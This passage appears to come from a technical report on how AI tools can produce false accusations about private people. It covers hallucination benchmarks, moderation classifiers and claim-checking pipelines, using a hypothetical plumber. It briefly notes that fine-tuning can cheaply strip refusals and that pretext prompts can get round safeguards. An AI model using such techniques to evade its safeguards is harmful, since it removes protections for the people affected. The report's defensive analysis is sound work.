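A model can be good at abstaining from questions but mediocre at summarising documents faithfully, or the reverse. Vectara, a company that sells tools for detecting unsupported output, tests summarising by giving each model more than 7,700 articles and telling it to summarise each one using only the information in it. Vectara's own detector then scores every summary between 0 and 1, and a score below 0.5 counts as a hallucination. The published rate is the share of summaries that fail, excluding articles the model declined to summarise.

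*GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) quotes Vectara's results of 22 October 2026. The newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI produced unfaithful summaries at rates between 6.5 and 19.2 percent. Gemini 4 Argon, which did so well at abstaining, had a rate of 12.1 percent, worse than the 7.0 percent of the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-4.1, from April 2025, had a lower rate than all four, at 5.6 percent. An integrator can't assume upgrading to a newer model will make its summaries more faithful.

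At those rates, a tool producing 1,000 summaries a day would produce between 65 and 192 with unsupported material. The reputation tool's figure could well be lower, because a plumber's reviews are short and simple, while Vectara includes long and technical articles and finds more errors in them. An unsupported statement may also be true, or false and harmless. The rates also include the detector's own mistakes.

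Oumi, which builds models that check claims, tested Google's AI Overviews for the New York Times by using SimpleQA questions as searches. The overviews were correct 85 percent of the time in October 2025, when they ran on Gemini 2, and 91 percent in February 2026, after the move to Gemini 3, according to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*. Webb (2026) explains in *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* that "correct" refers only to the answer to the question. An overview that gave the right founding year for a plumbing firm and added that its owner was a convicted fraudster would count as correct.

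Oumi also checked whether the passages each overview cited supported its claims, and the results were much worse. The cited passages supported 67 percent of 4,876 claims in the Gemini 3 overviews. Only 39 percent of the overviews were both correct and fully supported. On 158 searches that Oumi could compare across the two versions, the share of correct answers rose from 89 to 94 percent, while the share both correct and fully supported fell from 52 to 38 percent.

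Google objected that SimpleQA doesn't resemble what people search for and contains errors. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* puts the questions' error rate at about 3 percent. Those errors could shift the 91 percent figure a little but hardly affect whether a citation supports a claim. A more serious problem for the second measure is that Oumi couldn't see everything Google supplied to Gemini, so some claims that looked unsupported may have come from text the overview didn't cite. Oumi also used AI judges for both measures, and Webb describes only a small check by hand.

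None of these tests measures errors about people like the plumber, because a test needs someone who knows the right answers. In *MonperrusBench*, Monperrus (2026) met this need by testing 29 models on his own biography. He is a computer scientist with a public record of papers, so he is an easier case than most tradespeople. A developer could pay a few hundred private individuals to test models on their own biographies, and integrators would learn more about this risk from the results than from SimpleQA.

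### What survives prompting, fine-tuning and open release

Other companies can strengthen or undo much of what post-training achieves. An integrator can do either with prompt instructions alone or by fine-tuning the model (training it further on the integrator's own examples). When the weights are open (public), any company that hosts its own copy can do the same.

| | Under a new prompt | After fine-tuning | With open weights on another company's servers |
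| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refusal | Mostly survives, though some prompts get round it | Easy to weaken or remove | Survives if the host leaves the weights alone |
| Abstention | Stronger or weaker, depending on the instructions | Depends on the examples | Same, and the host controls both |
| Keeping to documents | Weaker if the prompt asks for details they lack | Depends on the examples | Same, and the host controls both |
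| The developer's own filters and account bans | Survive | Survive while the developer hosts the model | Gone, unless the host installs its own |

The reputation tool's prompt leaves little room for "I found nothing about him". A better prompt would state how bad an error is. In the Nature experiment, Kalai and colleagues found that models abstained more often when the stated confidence threshold was higher. The models were still overconfident at the stricter thresholds, so an instruction to answer only when 90 percent sure doesn't produce answers that are right 90 percent of the time.

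Fine-tuning can do unintended damage. Suppose the integrator trains the model on 5,000 well-written profiles of tradespeople, full of details that the model has never encountered. The model learns the facts in those profiles, but it may also learn to include specific details in a profile even when it doesn't know any. Kalai and colleagues cite research by Gekhman and colleagues in which fine-tuning on new information first reduced hallucinations and later increased them. Researchers have also repeatedly removed models' refusals with short, cheap rounds of fine-tuning. An API provider that offers fine-tuning as a service can inspect the examples, test the resulting model and decline to run it.

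When a model's weights are open, only the company hosting it can catch harmful output that training didn't prevent. A host that runs the weights unmodified gets whatever habits the developer trained in. But the weights don't include the developer's system prompt or its moderation classifiers (separate models that label text as safe or unsafe), and the developer can't suspend a customer. The developer can publish a classifier alongside the model, but the host can ignore it.

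With open weights, a careful integrator can fine-tune the model to abstain more, read the probability it assigns to each word, and keep using one version so that test results stay valid. But because the integrator controls the version, improvements don't spread automatically. When a developer reduces how often its hosted model invents accusations, it can move every customer to the new version. If the reputation tool runs on a downloaded copy, the plumber benefits from the improvement only once the integrator installs it.

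## Moderation classifiers and why they miss false accusations

Training doesn't prevent all harmful output, so another program has to catch the rest, and companies most often use a moderation classifier. The classifier receives text, such as a customer's prompt or the main model's reply, and estimates how likely it is to belong to each of a fixed list of harmful categories. The company using it sets a threshold for each category and decides what happens to text that scores above it.

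Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters* gives example scores for a reply that the filter blocked. Each category has one score for the probability that the text is harmful and another for how severe the harm would be. Google sorts both into four levels.

| | Probability | Severity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dangerous content | 0.95 (high) | 0.43 (medium) |
| Hate speech | 0.11 (negligible) | 0.28 (low) |
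| Harassment | 0.11 (negligible) | 0.19 (negligible) |
| Sexually explicit | 0.23 (negligible) | 0.09 (negligible) |

The filter blocked this reply as dangerous content. The integrator chooses whether blocking starts at the low, medium or high level, and that choice decides the outcome in another of Google's examples. The system prompt told the model to be as mean as possible, and the user asked for five disrespectful things to say to the universe after stubbing a toe in the dark. The reply scored 0.72 for the probability of harassment and 0.31 for its severity, both of which Google rates as medium. The strictest setting blocked it, but the setting that blocks only high scores would have let it through. Letting it through seems right, since the insults weren't aimed at a person.

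Some classifiers are themselves language models. Llama Guard 4, which Meta publishes for other companies to run, generates either "safe" or "unsafe" and follows "unsafe" with a code for the category of harm. Hugging Face's *Llama Guard 4 12B*, a copy of Meta's documentation on a site for sharing models, gives an example in which a question about making a bomb produces "unsafe" and the code for indiscriminate weapons. A company that wants a score can use the probability the model assigns to "unsafe".

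When Google's filter blocks a reply, it deletes the text and returns an error code, so the integrator's software has to show the customer something else. A company can also substitute a standard message, have a person review the text, or show it and log it. According to OpenAI's *Moderation*, companies should treat the scores as signals, not automatic decisions to block. Even a refusal can trigger a flag if it discusses the harmful thing the user asked for.

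Thresholds set on OpenAI's scores may also need adjusting over time, because OpenAI keeps upgrading the model that produces the scores. Google Cloud avoids this by not changing the adjustable filters for a released model, though they may change when the integrator moves to a newer model.

### Prompts, replies and streamed text

A filter on prompts can stop a harmful request before the main model generates anything. A filter on replies gives the model a chance to answer a bad request safely, and blocks only unsafe answers. In some of Meta's internal tests, filtering prompts with Llama Guard 4 reduced safety violations more than filtering replies did, but it also made the system refuse more often. Meta says using both adds security.

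A prompt filter does little to protect the plumber, because his customer types only a name. The integrator's software adds reviews and news stories to the request, which could cause false alarms if one describes a violent crime. The false conviction first appears in the reply or in the integrator's later editing, and a filter on the API provider's servers never checks the edited version. The integrator can check the final output for content harm by sending it to a classifier itself. OpenAI's moderation service is free and accepts text from any source.

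Streaming makes filtering replies harder. Many products display an answer word by word as the model generates it, so a filter that waits for the complete answer runs after the customer has read most of it. By default, Microsoft holds back each stretch of text until the filter has checked it. Amazon's service has the same default, which adds some delay, according to AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*.

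Both companies also offer an asynchronous mode, which sends the text immediately and checks it afterwards. The integrator's software has to remove any harmful text already on the screen. Microsoft suggests this mode for internal tools and creative writing assistants, and the default mode for customer-facing chatbots in regulated industries. OpenAI's optional scores arrive only after the reply is complete, so an integrator that wants to use them to block harmful text must hold back the whole reply.

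Removing a false accusation after display is usually too late, since one reader is enough for publication in defamation law. Checking text in pieces also has a weakness, because a filter that judges each piece separately can judge an accusation without the words that qualify it. For example, one piece might end with "a former client accused him of fraud" and the next begin with "but later admitted that she had the wrong man".

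### What the main providers run by default

The three API providers below start from quite different settings.

| | Runs by default | Optional | What the integrator can switch off |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI API | Checks for biological, chemical and cyber risks | Scores in 13 categories for prompts and replies | The optional scores |
| Gemini API (Google) | Protection against a few severe harms, such as child exploitation | Filters for harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit content, dangerous content and attempts to bypass the filters | The optional filters, which start switched off |
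| Azure OpenAI (Microsoft) | Filters for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, plus checks for attempts to bypass safeguards and for protected text and code | Stricter or looser thresholds | The filters, with Microsoft's approval |

OpenAI's optional scores don't block anything by themselves. The model still generates its reply, and the integrator has to check the scores and act on them. OpenAI also imposes checks on its customers, but these use its view of their traffic to find dangerous users, not false sentences that recur in several products. Since introducing GPT-5, OpenAI has sorted requests by risk, and it currently restricts users over suspicious biological or chemical activity. An organisation that repeatedly exceeds the high-risk threshold receives errors and a warning email, and it loses access if the requests continue, usually for seven days. OpenAI also returns errors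 for requests that it suspects of involving cyberattacks.

Google also leaves most filtering to the integrator. According to Google's *Safety settings*, the adjustable filters are off by default for Gemini 2.5 and later models because the models are safe enough without them for most uses. Google therefore relies mainly on training to prevent ordinary harmful content. According to Google's *Understand and configure safety settings*, the protections that nobody can disable cover severe harms such as child exploitation, cyberattacks and dangerous weapons.

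Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its own cloud service, instead turns filtering on by default. Its four main filters check both prompts and replies and block anything rated medium severity or above. Any customer can change the thresholds but needs Microsoft's approval to turn the filters partly or fully off. For some other models in its catalogue, Microsoft lets customers disable filtering themselves.

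An integrator can thus buy access to an OpenAI model from Microsoft with a filter for hateful replies included, or buy it from OpenAI and have to build the blocking step itself. A small firm that switches between them to save money could easily overlook the difference. A rule that made the API provider responsible for content harm would at least have to specify which filters stay on.

None of the three companies has a category for defamation. The nearest is harassment, which OpenAI defines as harassing language towards any target and Google defines as abusive, threatening or bullying content. A calm sentence falsely stating that a plumber has a fraud conviction fits neither definition, so even the strictest filter settings probably wouldn't stop it.

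### How much Llama Guard 4 catches

Llama Guard 4 has a defamation category, and Meta has published test results for the model as a whole. The model dates from 29 April 2025, according to NVIDIA's *Llama-Guard-4-12B Overview*. Meta tested it as a filter on replies, using its own examples. The last two columns below apply Meta's rates to a hypothetical product that generates 10,000 replies, 100 of them unsafe.

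| | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | Unsafe replies caught, of 100 | Safe replies flagged, of 9,900 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | 69% | 11% | 69 | 1,089 |
| Seven other languages | 43% | 3% | 43 | 297 |

In English, the classifier would miss almost a third of the unsafe replies, and about 94 percent of the replies it flagged would be safe. An integrator that blocked every flagged reply would also block more than a tenth of its good answers.

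The seven other languages are French, German, Hindi, Italian, Portuguese, Spanish and Thai. Both rates are lower in these languages, which suggests that the classifier flags text less readily as well as less accurately. The new version caught a higher share of unsafe replies than Llama Guard 3 in English, by 4 percentage points, but a lower share in the other languages, by 2 points. Microsoft also warns that its main text filters may work less well outside the eight languages it trained and tested them on.

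In March 2026, Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* still described Llama Guard 4 as the company's latest safeguard model. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) lists several more recent classifiers from other developers, including Qwen3Guard and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard. They are hard to compare with Llama Guard 4 because each developer defines harm differently, and Meta left competitors out of its own test for that reason.

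The English figures average 13 equally weighted categories, and Meta gives no separate figure for defamation. It defines the category as replies that are "both verifiably false and likely to injure a living person's reputation". It warns that judging defamation, intellectual property and elections fully may require current factual knowledge. The reputation tool is a product where these harms matter a great deal, and for such products Meta recommends "more complex systems", though it calls Llama Guard 4 a good baseline for general use.

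The other categories don't cover false accusations. Llama Guard 4's category for non-violent crimes includes fraud, but only replies that enable, encourage or endorse it, so a sentence accusing the plumber of fraud falls outside the category.

### Two identical sentences

Meta's warning understates the problem, because no classifier of this kind could catch some false accusations, however well it was trained. Suppose two plumbers in the same town share a name, and only one has been convicted of fraud. If the reputation tool generates the same sentence about each of them, saying he was convicted of fraud, the classifier can't tell from the wording which statement is true and which is defamatory.

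A classifier calculates a score from the text, so a true accusation and a false one with the same wording get the same score. Any threshold either flags both or lets both through. (If the classifier has some randomness, both still have the same chance of being flagged.) With 100 such pairs, a threshold that catches 70 of the false accusations also flags 70 of the true ones. The catch rate equals the false-alarm rate at every threshold, so the classifier does no better on these pairs than flagging at random.

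A larger model wouldn't help, because the missing information is about the men and the classifier receives only the sentence. A human moderator who saw only the sentence would have the same difficulty.

One can object that most false accusations have no matching true accusation. Some are implausible on their face, and a classifier can use that implausibility to flag them. It may also have learned facts about well-known people during training, so it could recognise that a serving senator is not a convicted murderer. A classifier could therefore do better than chance on a varied collection of accusations, and it could look quite good on a test made up mostly of accusations against celebrities.

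Neither advantage helps the plumber much. Fraud is a believable accusation against a tradesman, and the training text probably contains almost nothing about him. A classifier that relied on plausibility would judge him by how often similar accusations against other plumbers are true. Remembered facts also go out of date, so a conviction from last month may look false, and one that has since been overturned may look true.

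The argument applies only to checks that work from the sentence alone. If the check also receives a licence number, an address or a court record, the inputs for the two men can differ, and so can the scores. A claim checker can use such records because it splits an output into single statements and tests each against evidence.

### What AILuminate tests under defamation

Meta based Llama Guard 4's categories on those of MLCommons, an industry association that runs AI benchmarks. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes MLCommons' safety benchmark for chatbots. A company choosing a model might reasonably look at the model's defamation grade on this benchmark, so it matters what the grade measures.

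The benchmark sends a chatbot 12,000 prompts, 1,000 for each of 12 hazards, and measures the share of replies that break its rules. Under defamation, a reply fails if it is verifiably false and likely to injure the reputation of a living person. A damaging statement passes if it appears to be true, or if it is about a fictional character or someone who has been dead for at least 25 years.

The prompts imitate two kinds of malicious or vulnerable user. One asks directly for a harmful reply, and the other uses a simple pretext, such as claiming to be a safety researcher. For defamation, this presumably means asking the chatbot to write something false about someone. The plumber's customer, however, wants accurate information. A chatbot could refuse all 1,000 malicious requests and still invent a conviction when she types the plumber's name.

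A group of language models judges the replies. These judges can't verify an accusation against someone obscure from a prompt and a reply any better than a moderation classifier can. Three human raters labelled each example in the data that MLCommons used to adapt some of the judges. Ghosh and colleagues report that raters tended to mark truly ambiguous content as acceptable, and a plausible accusation against a stranger may well look ambiguous. But Ghosh and colleagues designed the judges to miss as few violations as possible, which produces many false alarms. They consider the judges' mistakes the largest source of error they have observed.

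Four of the five grades depend on a comparison with small, openly available models. The exception is "Excellent", which requires a system to break the rules in no more than 0.1 percent of its replies. If the reference figure for defamation were 2 percent, a chatbot that failed 1 percent of the time would earn "Very Good" and one that failed 4 percent would earn "Fair". The defamation grade can also include other failures. For example, if a prompt asks for a smear and the reply explains how to commit a crime, the reply counts as a failure even if it contains no defamation.

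An integrator can use the grade to see how readily a model writes smears on request. That is useful for a general chatbot, where users may ask for them. For the reputation tool, an error rate on ordinary questions about private individuals would be much more informative.

### Classifiers that apply an integrator's own rules

Some newer classifiers apply a policy that the integrator writes in ordinary language, rather than a fixed list of categories. The classifier receives the policy along with the text and decides whether the text breaks any of the rules. The reputation tool's policy might ban any mention of a conviction unless a court record in the request reports it. It might also make an exception for convictions that the tradesperson has publicly acknowledged, and require a matching licence number whenever two people share a name.

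Zhang and colleagues tested how well models apply such policies. Their benchmark, SafePyramid, contains 1,000 conversations in ten areas, including defamation, with three policies for each conversation. The first policy has about 16 rules, which the model can apply one at a time. The second adds exceptions and conditions, bringing the total to about 29 rules. The third has a similar structure but uses invented terms that the model must learn from the policy. The model must list every rule that the conversation breaks, typically five to seven. An answer is an exact match only if it includes all of those rules and no others.

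| Exact matches (%) | Separate rules | With exceptions and conditions | Invented terms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 54.0 | 35.3 | 12.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.1 | 30.4 | 13.7 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy at once | 38.6 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5 | 42.3 | 8.0 |

The first two are general-purpose models, and the third is a classifier built to accept custom policies. When the classifier was given the whole policy at once, it almost never produced the right list if the rules had exceptions. It did far better when the testers gathered the relevant context for each rule beforehand and had it judge one rule at a time. An integrator could do the same, but it would need someone to organise the policy and would have to run the classifier about 29 times per conversation.

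These scores make the models look worse than they might be in practice, because one missed rule makes an otherwise correct list count as wrong. With separate rules, GPT-5.5's answers differed from the answer key on about 10 percent of the rules that either marked as broken. An integrator that only needs to know whether to block a reply can also tolerate some errors about which rule the reply broke. OpenAI has since released newer models, which may do better. Still, 10 percent is a substantial error rate for the easiest of the three policies.

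Zhang and colleagues found that models often classified text by a keyword, regardless of who was making the statement or whether the text denied it. GPT-5.5 sometimes treated a claim as the chatbot's own when the chatbot had attributed it to someone else or rejected it. In the reputation tool, a classifier that makes this error might flag "we found no record of a fraud conviction" as an accusation of fraud. Models also often applied an exception in a policy because a single phrase seemed to fit, despite other details that ruled it out.

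SafePyramid doesn't test whether models can recognise false statements about real people, because its conversations are fictional. A custom policy also can't solve the problem of the identical sentences, because a classifier given a rule against false accusations would still have to guess which accusations are false, as Llama Guard 4 does with its defamation category.

A more useful rule would cover all accusations. A classifier can detect that a sentence accuses a named person of a crime without determining whether the accusation is true. The integrator could then withhold the sentence or send it to a claim checker, while still showing the opening hours and customer ratings. Withholding every flagged sentence would also hide the namesake's real conviction, so the rule's usefulness depends on how accurately the flagged sentences are checked.

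## How a claim checker works

The integrator can run a claim checker on every answer, or only on sentences that a classifier has flagged as accusations. To follow one answer through the steps, suppose the plumber's name is John Doe, he works in a town called Springfield, and the reputation tool is about to display this paragraph:

"John Doe has run a plumbing firm in Springfield since 2012. He is the friendliest plumber in town. In 2019 a former client accused him of fraud, and he was convicted the following year."

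The client did accuse him, but no court convicted him. A checker might break the paragraph down like this:

| Claim after splitting | With its context restored | Check it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| He has run a plumbing firm since 2012 | John Doe of Springfield has run a plumbing firm since 2012 | Yes |
| The firm is in Springfield | John Doe's plumbing firm is in Springfield | Yes |
| He is the friendliest plumber in town | | No, this is an opinion |
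| A former client accused him of fraud in 2019 | A former client accused John Doe, the Springfield plumber, of fraud in 2019 | Yes |
| He was convicted the following year | A court convicted John Doe, the Springfield plumber, of fraud in 2020 | Yes |

### Splitting the answer

Checkers split sentences because a sentence can be partly true, like the last one about Doe. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) established the method on biographies written by language models. About 40 percent of the sentences in ChatGPT's biographies mixed supported and unsupported information.

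It isn't obvious how finely to split a text into claims. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, point out that a claim about plastic bag bans in two states can be split into one claim per state, and eventually into claims like "California exists". Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026), in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, compared several splitters on the same tests. FActScore's instructions produced an average of 22.9 claims per text, and another method produced 1.7. Very fine splitting wastes searches on trivia. With very coarse splitting, the conviction may stay in the same claim as the true accusation, and a careless judge may pass both.

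Splitting can also change what a sentence means. "A former client said Doe was a fraudster" becomes a much more damaging claim if the splitter drops "a former client said". Magomere and colleagues therefore make their splitter list relationships such as attribution, cause and negation before it writes any claims. Metropolitansky and Larson tested four splitters and found that 99 percent of the claims from the best two followed from the original text, compared with 89 percent from the worst.

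The splitter is usually a language model, and it may use what it learned in training to correct an error instead of copying it. The checker then approves the corrected claim, but the customer still reads the wrong one. Yen (2026), in *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, altered a year in each of 176 biographies of well-known people and had a small open model split them. When the instructions invited the model to correct mistakes, 4.3 percent of its claims contradicted the biography. Under ordinary instructions the figure was between 0.2 and 0.5 percent, and many of those cases were other faults, such as the fragment "Louis, Missouri, was an influential poet", presumably produced because the software took the full stop in "St. Louis" for the end of a sentence.

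Silent correction is a small risk for Doe, because the model has no information about him that it could use to change a claim. Telling the splitter to use only the passage still does no harm. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) goes further and has the splitter copy claims word for word. But a copied claim may read "he was convicted the following year", which nobody can check without knowing who "he" is.

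### Restoring context and choosing what to check

According to *TriQua* (2026), some checkers restore names and dates in a separate step after splitting text into claims, and others do both at once. VeriScore, which does both at once, gives its splitter the user's question along with up to three sentences before the one being split and one after (Song, Kim and Iyyer, *VERISCORE*, 2024).

Some sentences remain ambiguous even in context. In "Doe fell out with his partner after he was convicted of fraud", either man could be the one convicted. Metropolitansky and Larson's system, Claimify, labels such sentences "Cannot be disambiguated" and extracts no claims from them, which is sensible when the aim is to avoid checking the wrong claim. But an integrator that uses Claimify as a filter has to treat the label as a failed check, because otherwise the most ambiguous accusations reach the customer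 unchecked.

A claim can also look complete but lack important context. Metropolitansky and Larson imagine a sentence calling a man named Miller the architect of a president's immigration policies. A splitter might reduce this to "Miller has been described as an architect", and a page about a Miller who designs buildings might then be taken as support. In their test with Google Search, restoring the missing context reversed the verdict on 11 to 13 percent of each of the four splitters' claims. If the claim about Doe omits "Springfield", the search may return the criminal record of another John Doe.

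The checker then selects which claims to test. VeriScore skips opinions, advice and fiction, which makes sense because no evidence could settle them. But a selective checker also skips things it should test. Metropolitansky and Larson found that VeriScore's splitter missed 44 percent of the checkable pieces of information in a set of chatbot answers. Claimify and SAFE, a checker built by another team, missed 12 to 13 percent.

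A missed claim matters little to a researcher comparing two models' accuracy over thousands of answers, but in a live product it reaches the customer unchecked. The integrator should therefore prefer a splitter that includes too much, even if it sometimes sends an opinion to be checked. *ContextClaim* (2026) found that opinions are most easily mistaken for claims when they name real people or institutions.

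### Finding evidence and judging the claim

A claim about Doe's conviction needs to be checked against a court record or a news report, not forty customer reviews. Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, tested the effect of matching evidence to claims, using rumours that had spread on Twitter. Splitting a rumour into parts helped a model reach the right verdict when each part came with its own matching passage, but didn't help, and often made the verdict worse, when every part came with the same block of evidence. Many integrators will have only a single block, because their software pastes all the retrieved documents into one request.

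A claim checker that judges passages one at a time can also miss conflicts between them. Suppose one document reports that a 71-year-old John Doe was convicted, and another mentions that the plumber left school in 2005. Neither is suspicious alone, but together they show that the convicted man and the plumber are different people. *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* (2026) cites research showing that a system can't detect unresolved conflicts or missing links when it scores each passage independently.

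The judge, normally another language model, can find that the evidence supports a claim, contradicts it or doesn't settle it. Song and colleagues had people judge 320 claims against search results. The results supported 55 percent of them, contradicted only 9 claims and left about 42 percent unsettled. VeriScore labels both contradicted and unsettled claims "unsupported". According to *eTracer* (2026), most grounding methods don't separate them either.

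Treating contradicted and unsupported claims alike does little harm when the claim is an accusation, since the tool should display neither kind. The distinction matters more when the software repairs a claim. If a licence record contradicts the year 2012, the software can insert the right year, but if no document mentions a year, it can only remove the claim.

### Acting on a failed claim

If the claim about Doe's conviction fails the check, the integrator can block the whole paragraph, rewrite it without the claim, add a qualification, or send it to a person. Blocking is safest for Doe, but it also hides his opening year and good reviews.

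Rewriting an answer to remove doubtful claims keeps more of it than withholding the whole answer. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) removed the half of the claims that a checker scored lowest from biographies by Gemini 2.5 Flash. This raised the share of correct claims from 72 percent to about 90 percent. They warn that readers may trust the remaining errors more because the edited text sounds more confident, so their software also reports the original answer and every claim's score.

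Removing a claim can also make a paragraph more damaging. Suppose the text read "prosecutors charged Doe with fraud, but the jury acquitted him". If the checker finds a report of the charge but none of the acquittal, the software deletes the acquittal and leaves the charge. An integrator should remove the entire accusation in such cases. It should also check the rewritten text, because the model that rewrites it can introduce new errors.

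A qualification such as "we could not confirm this" is reasonable for a claim about the year a business opened. If the claim is about a criminal conviction, the customer still reads about the conviction and will probably hire someone else.

Sending the paragraph to a person takes longer and works only if that person has access to better records. It suits claims the checker can't clearly answer. Akhter and colleagues found that a checker that abstained on doubtful parts of a rumour harmed the final verdict less than one that gave confident wrong labels.

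### FActScore and the one ruinous falsehood

A company comparing two models or two versions of its product needs a number for a whole answer. Min and colleagues proposed one that has become standard:

FActScore = supported claims / all claims

A model's score is the average over all the answers it gave, excluding requests it declined. "Supported" means supported by a chosen source, such as Wikipedia, rather than true in general. Min and colleagues acknowledge that the formula gives every claim equal weight. They applied it to biographies, where they considered its assumptions reasonable.

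Weighting every claim equally is a serious defect in a reputation tool. Suppose a summary of Doe contains 20 claims, 19 correct ones and the invented conviction. Its FActScore is 19/20, or 95 percent. Another 20-claim summary that gets four opening dates and street names wrong scores only 80 percent, though Doe would much prefer it. The model could even raise the first summary's score to 29/30, or 97 percent, by adding ten true claims about opening hours and service vans, and the customer would still think Doe had been convicted of fraud.

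An average is therefore useful for choosing a model but not for deciding whether to display a particular paragraph. Magomere and colleagues use a stricter rule in some of their tests, counting a passage as supported only if every claim in it is. Bouchard and colleagues considered a similar rule, scoring an answer by its least trustworthy claim. That score predicted an answer's overall accuracy less well than the average did, but they note that it may suit high-risk uses, where flagging any doubtful claim matters more. A reputation tool could apply the strict rule only to accusations and tolerate some doubt in claims about service vans.

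### True facts about two people

A biography can have a perfect FActScore and still be defamatory. In *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, Chiang and Lee (2024) asked language models for biographies of people who share a name with others on Wikipedia. One model wrote that Dick Hanley was born in 1936 and died in 1970. The birth year belongs to a swimmer and the death year to a man in American football. Wikipedia supports each claim, so the biography's FActScore is 100 percent even though the man it describes never existed.

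Chiang and Lee's alternative, D-FActScore, adds two steps. The checker first groups the claims that a reader would take to be about the same person. It then finds the real person who best fits each group, and tests the group only against information about that person:

D-FActScore = claims supported by the matched person's own records / all claims

The table applies both scores to four possible summaries of Doe, each with 20 claims.

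| Summary | FActScore | D-FActScore |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All 20 claims are true of him | 100% | 100% |
| 19 are true, and the model invented a conviction | 95% | 95% |
| 19 are true, and the conviction belongs to another John Doe | 100% | 95% |
| 16 are true, and four minor details are wrong | 80% | 80% |

D-FActScore detects the namesake's conviction, which FActScore can't. But it is still an average, so it rates both defamatory summaries above the harmless one with four small mistakes.

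The models Chiang and Lee tested, all now old, often mixed up people with the same name. Human raters gave biographies by Llama-2-13b-chat a FActScore of 94.8 but a D-FActScore of only 78.4. Tulu, another open model, had a lower FActScore than Llama but a higher D-FActScore, because it copied less from the documents and kept people apart better. ChatGPT's D-FActScore was only about 6 points below its FActScore, mostly because it wrote a separate biography for each person with the name. When software replaced the human raters, Llama's D-FActScore rose to 86.4, so the automatic version missed part of the problem.

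The method depends on a separate set of records for each person. Wikipedia provides this because each Dick Hanley has his own page. Chiang and Lee acknowledge that the method is harder to apply to someone known only from scattered web pages, because the checker first has to work out which pages are about the same person. The integrator can keep tradespeople's records separate if it retrieves them by licence number. A company that receives only the finished paragraph and the name "John Doe" has little chance of working out which records are his.

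### Three sources of evidence

Checkers differ most in what they compare a claim with. A grounding check uses only the documents supplied with the answer. An open-web check searches for its own evidence. An uncertainty check measures how consistently the model repeats the claim, without using outside evidence.

| | What it needs | Who can run it on a live answer | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
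| Grounding check | The answer and the retrieved documents | The integrator, on the final output; the API provider, on the request and the unedited reply | Errors in the documents, and documents about the wrong person |
| Open-web check | The answer and a search engine | The integrator, on the final output; the API provider, on the unedited reply | Falsehoods that the web repeats |
| Uncertainty check | Several more replies to the same request | The API provider, or an integrator that pays for the extra replies | Errors the model makes every time |

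The developer can run all three, but only while testing a model.

A grounding check is the natural choice for the reputation tool because the tool already has the documents. It is also practical for a small firm. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* describes a checker whose splitter runs on consumer hardware.

Checking claims against the open web can help when the retrieved documents are wrong or incomplete. VeriScore uses each claim as a Google query and reads up to ten results. SAFE writes up to five queries for each claim. *EAVer* (Zheng, Zheng et al., 2026) trains a single model to manage the whole process, including deciding whether to search. All three depend on what the web contains, which for Doe may be a few reviews and another person's criminal record.

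Uncertainty checks rest on the idea that a model tends to repeat what it knows and vary what it makes up. In the simplest version that Bouchard and colleagues tested, the company requests several more replies and calculates

confidence in a claim = average probability that each other reply implies the claim

If only one of five other replies clearly implies that Doe has a conviction, the claim scores about 0.2. The score ranks claims by how suspicious they are, but 0.2 doesn't mean a 20 percent chance of being true. Five extra replies were usually enough, and more complicated methods did little better.

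Some other uncertainty checks use the probability the model assigned to each word, which an API provider has but doesn't always pass on. Bouchard and colleagues couldn't get these probabilities for one of their five models.

Bouchard and colleagues tested models answering from memory, but in the reputation tool every reply would draw on the same retrieved documents. If one of those documents is the other John Doe's court record, the model may well report the conviction in all six replies, and the check would score that agreement as high confidence. Uncertainty checks therefore suit a chatbot that answers without documents much better than this tool. The tests also used topics with long encyclopedia articles, and Bouchard and colleagues caution that the results may not hold for less documented ones.

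### What checking costs

Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues (2025), in *VeriFastScore*, counted the work VeriScore does on a typical answer of 14 sentences and 23 claims. VeriScore calls a model 14 times to extract the claims, runs 23 searches, and calls a model 23 more times to judge the claims. This takes about 100 seconds, far longer than a customer will wait for a paragraph. The researchers' own checker extracts and judges all the claims in one pass and is 6.6 times faster, which would cut the time to about 15 seconds. But it disagreed with VeriScore's verdict on 18 percent of the claims and missed another 15 percent.

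In one comparison by Zheng and colleagues, earlier pipelines that check claims one by one made between 35.9 and 103.7 searches per answer, while EAVer made 3.42. At those rates, a tool that produces 1,000 summaries a day would need at least 35,900 searches with the earlier pipelines and about 3,400 with EAVer. Averaged over the study's two main test sets, the alternative that used the fewest searches, VeriFastScore, made 15.6 per answer, compared with 3.1 for EAVer. These counts exclude calls to language models, which can also be numerous. SAFE, for example, may need 13 calls and searches for a single claim.

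EAVer reduces the number of searches by grouping claims about the same person or event, searching once for the group, and keeping notes to reuse. It skips the search when it is highly confident of every claim in a group. Both methods need care in a reputation tool. If EAVer groups claims by name alone, one search result about the wrong John Doe can affect the verdict on every claim in the group. In one test, EAVer was wrong about 15 percent of the claims it was highly confident of, so the integrator should require a search for every accusation.

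Uncertainty checks vary by a similar amount in how many language model calls they need. With five extra replies, the simple version needs six additional calls, including one to split the answer into claims. Another version turns each claim into a question and asks it repeatedly. By Bouchard and colleagues' formula, it would need about 176 calls for an answer with 25 claims, and it performed worse than the simple version.

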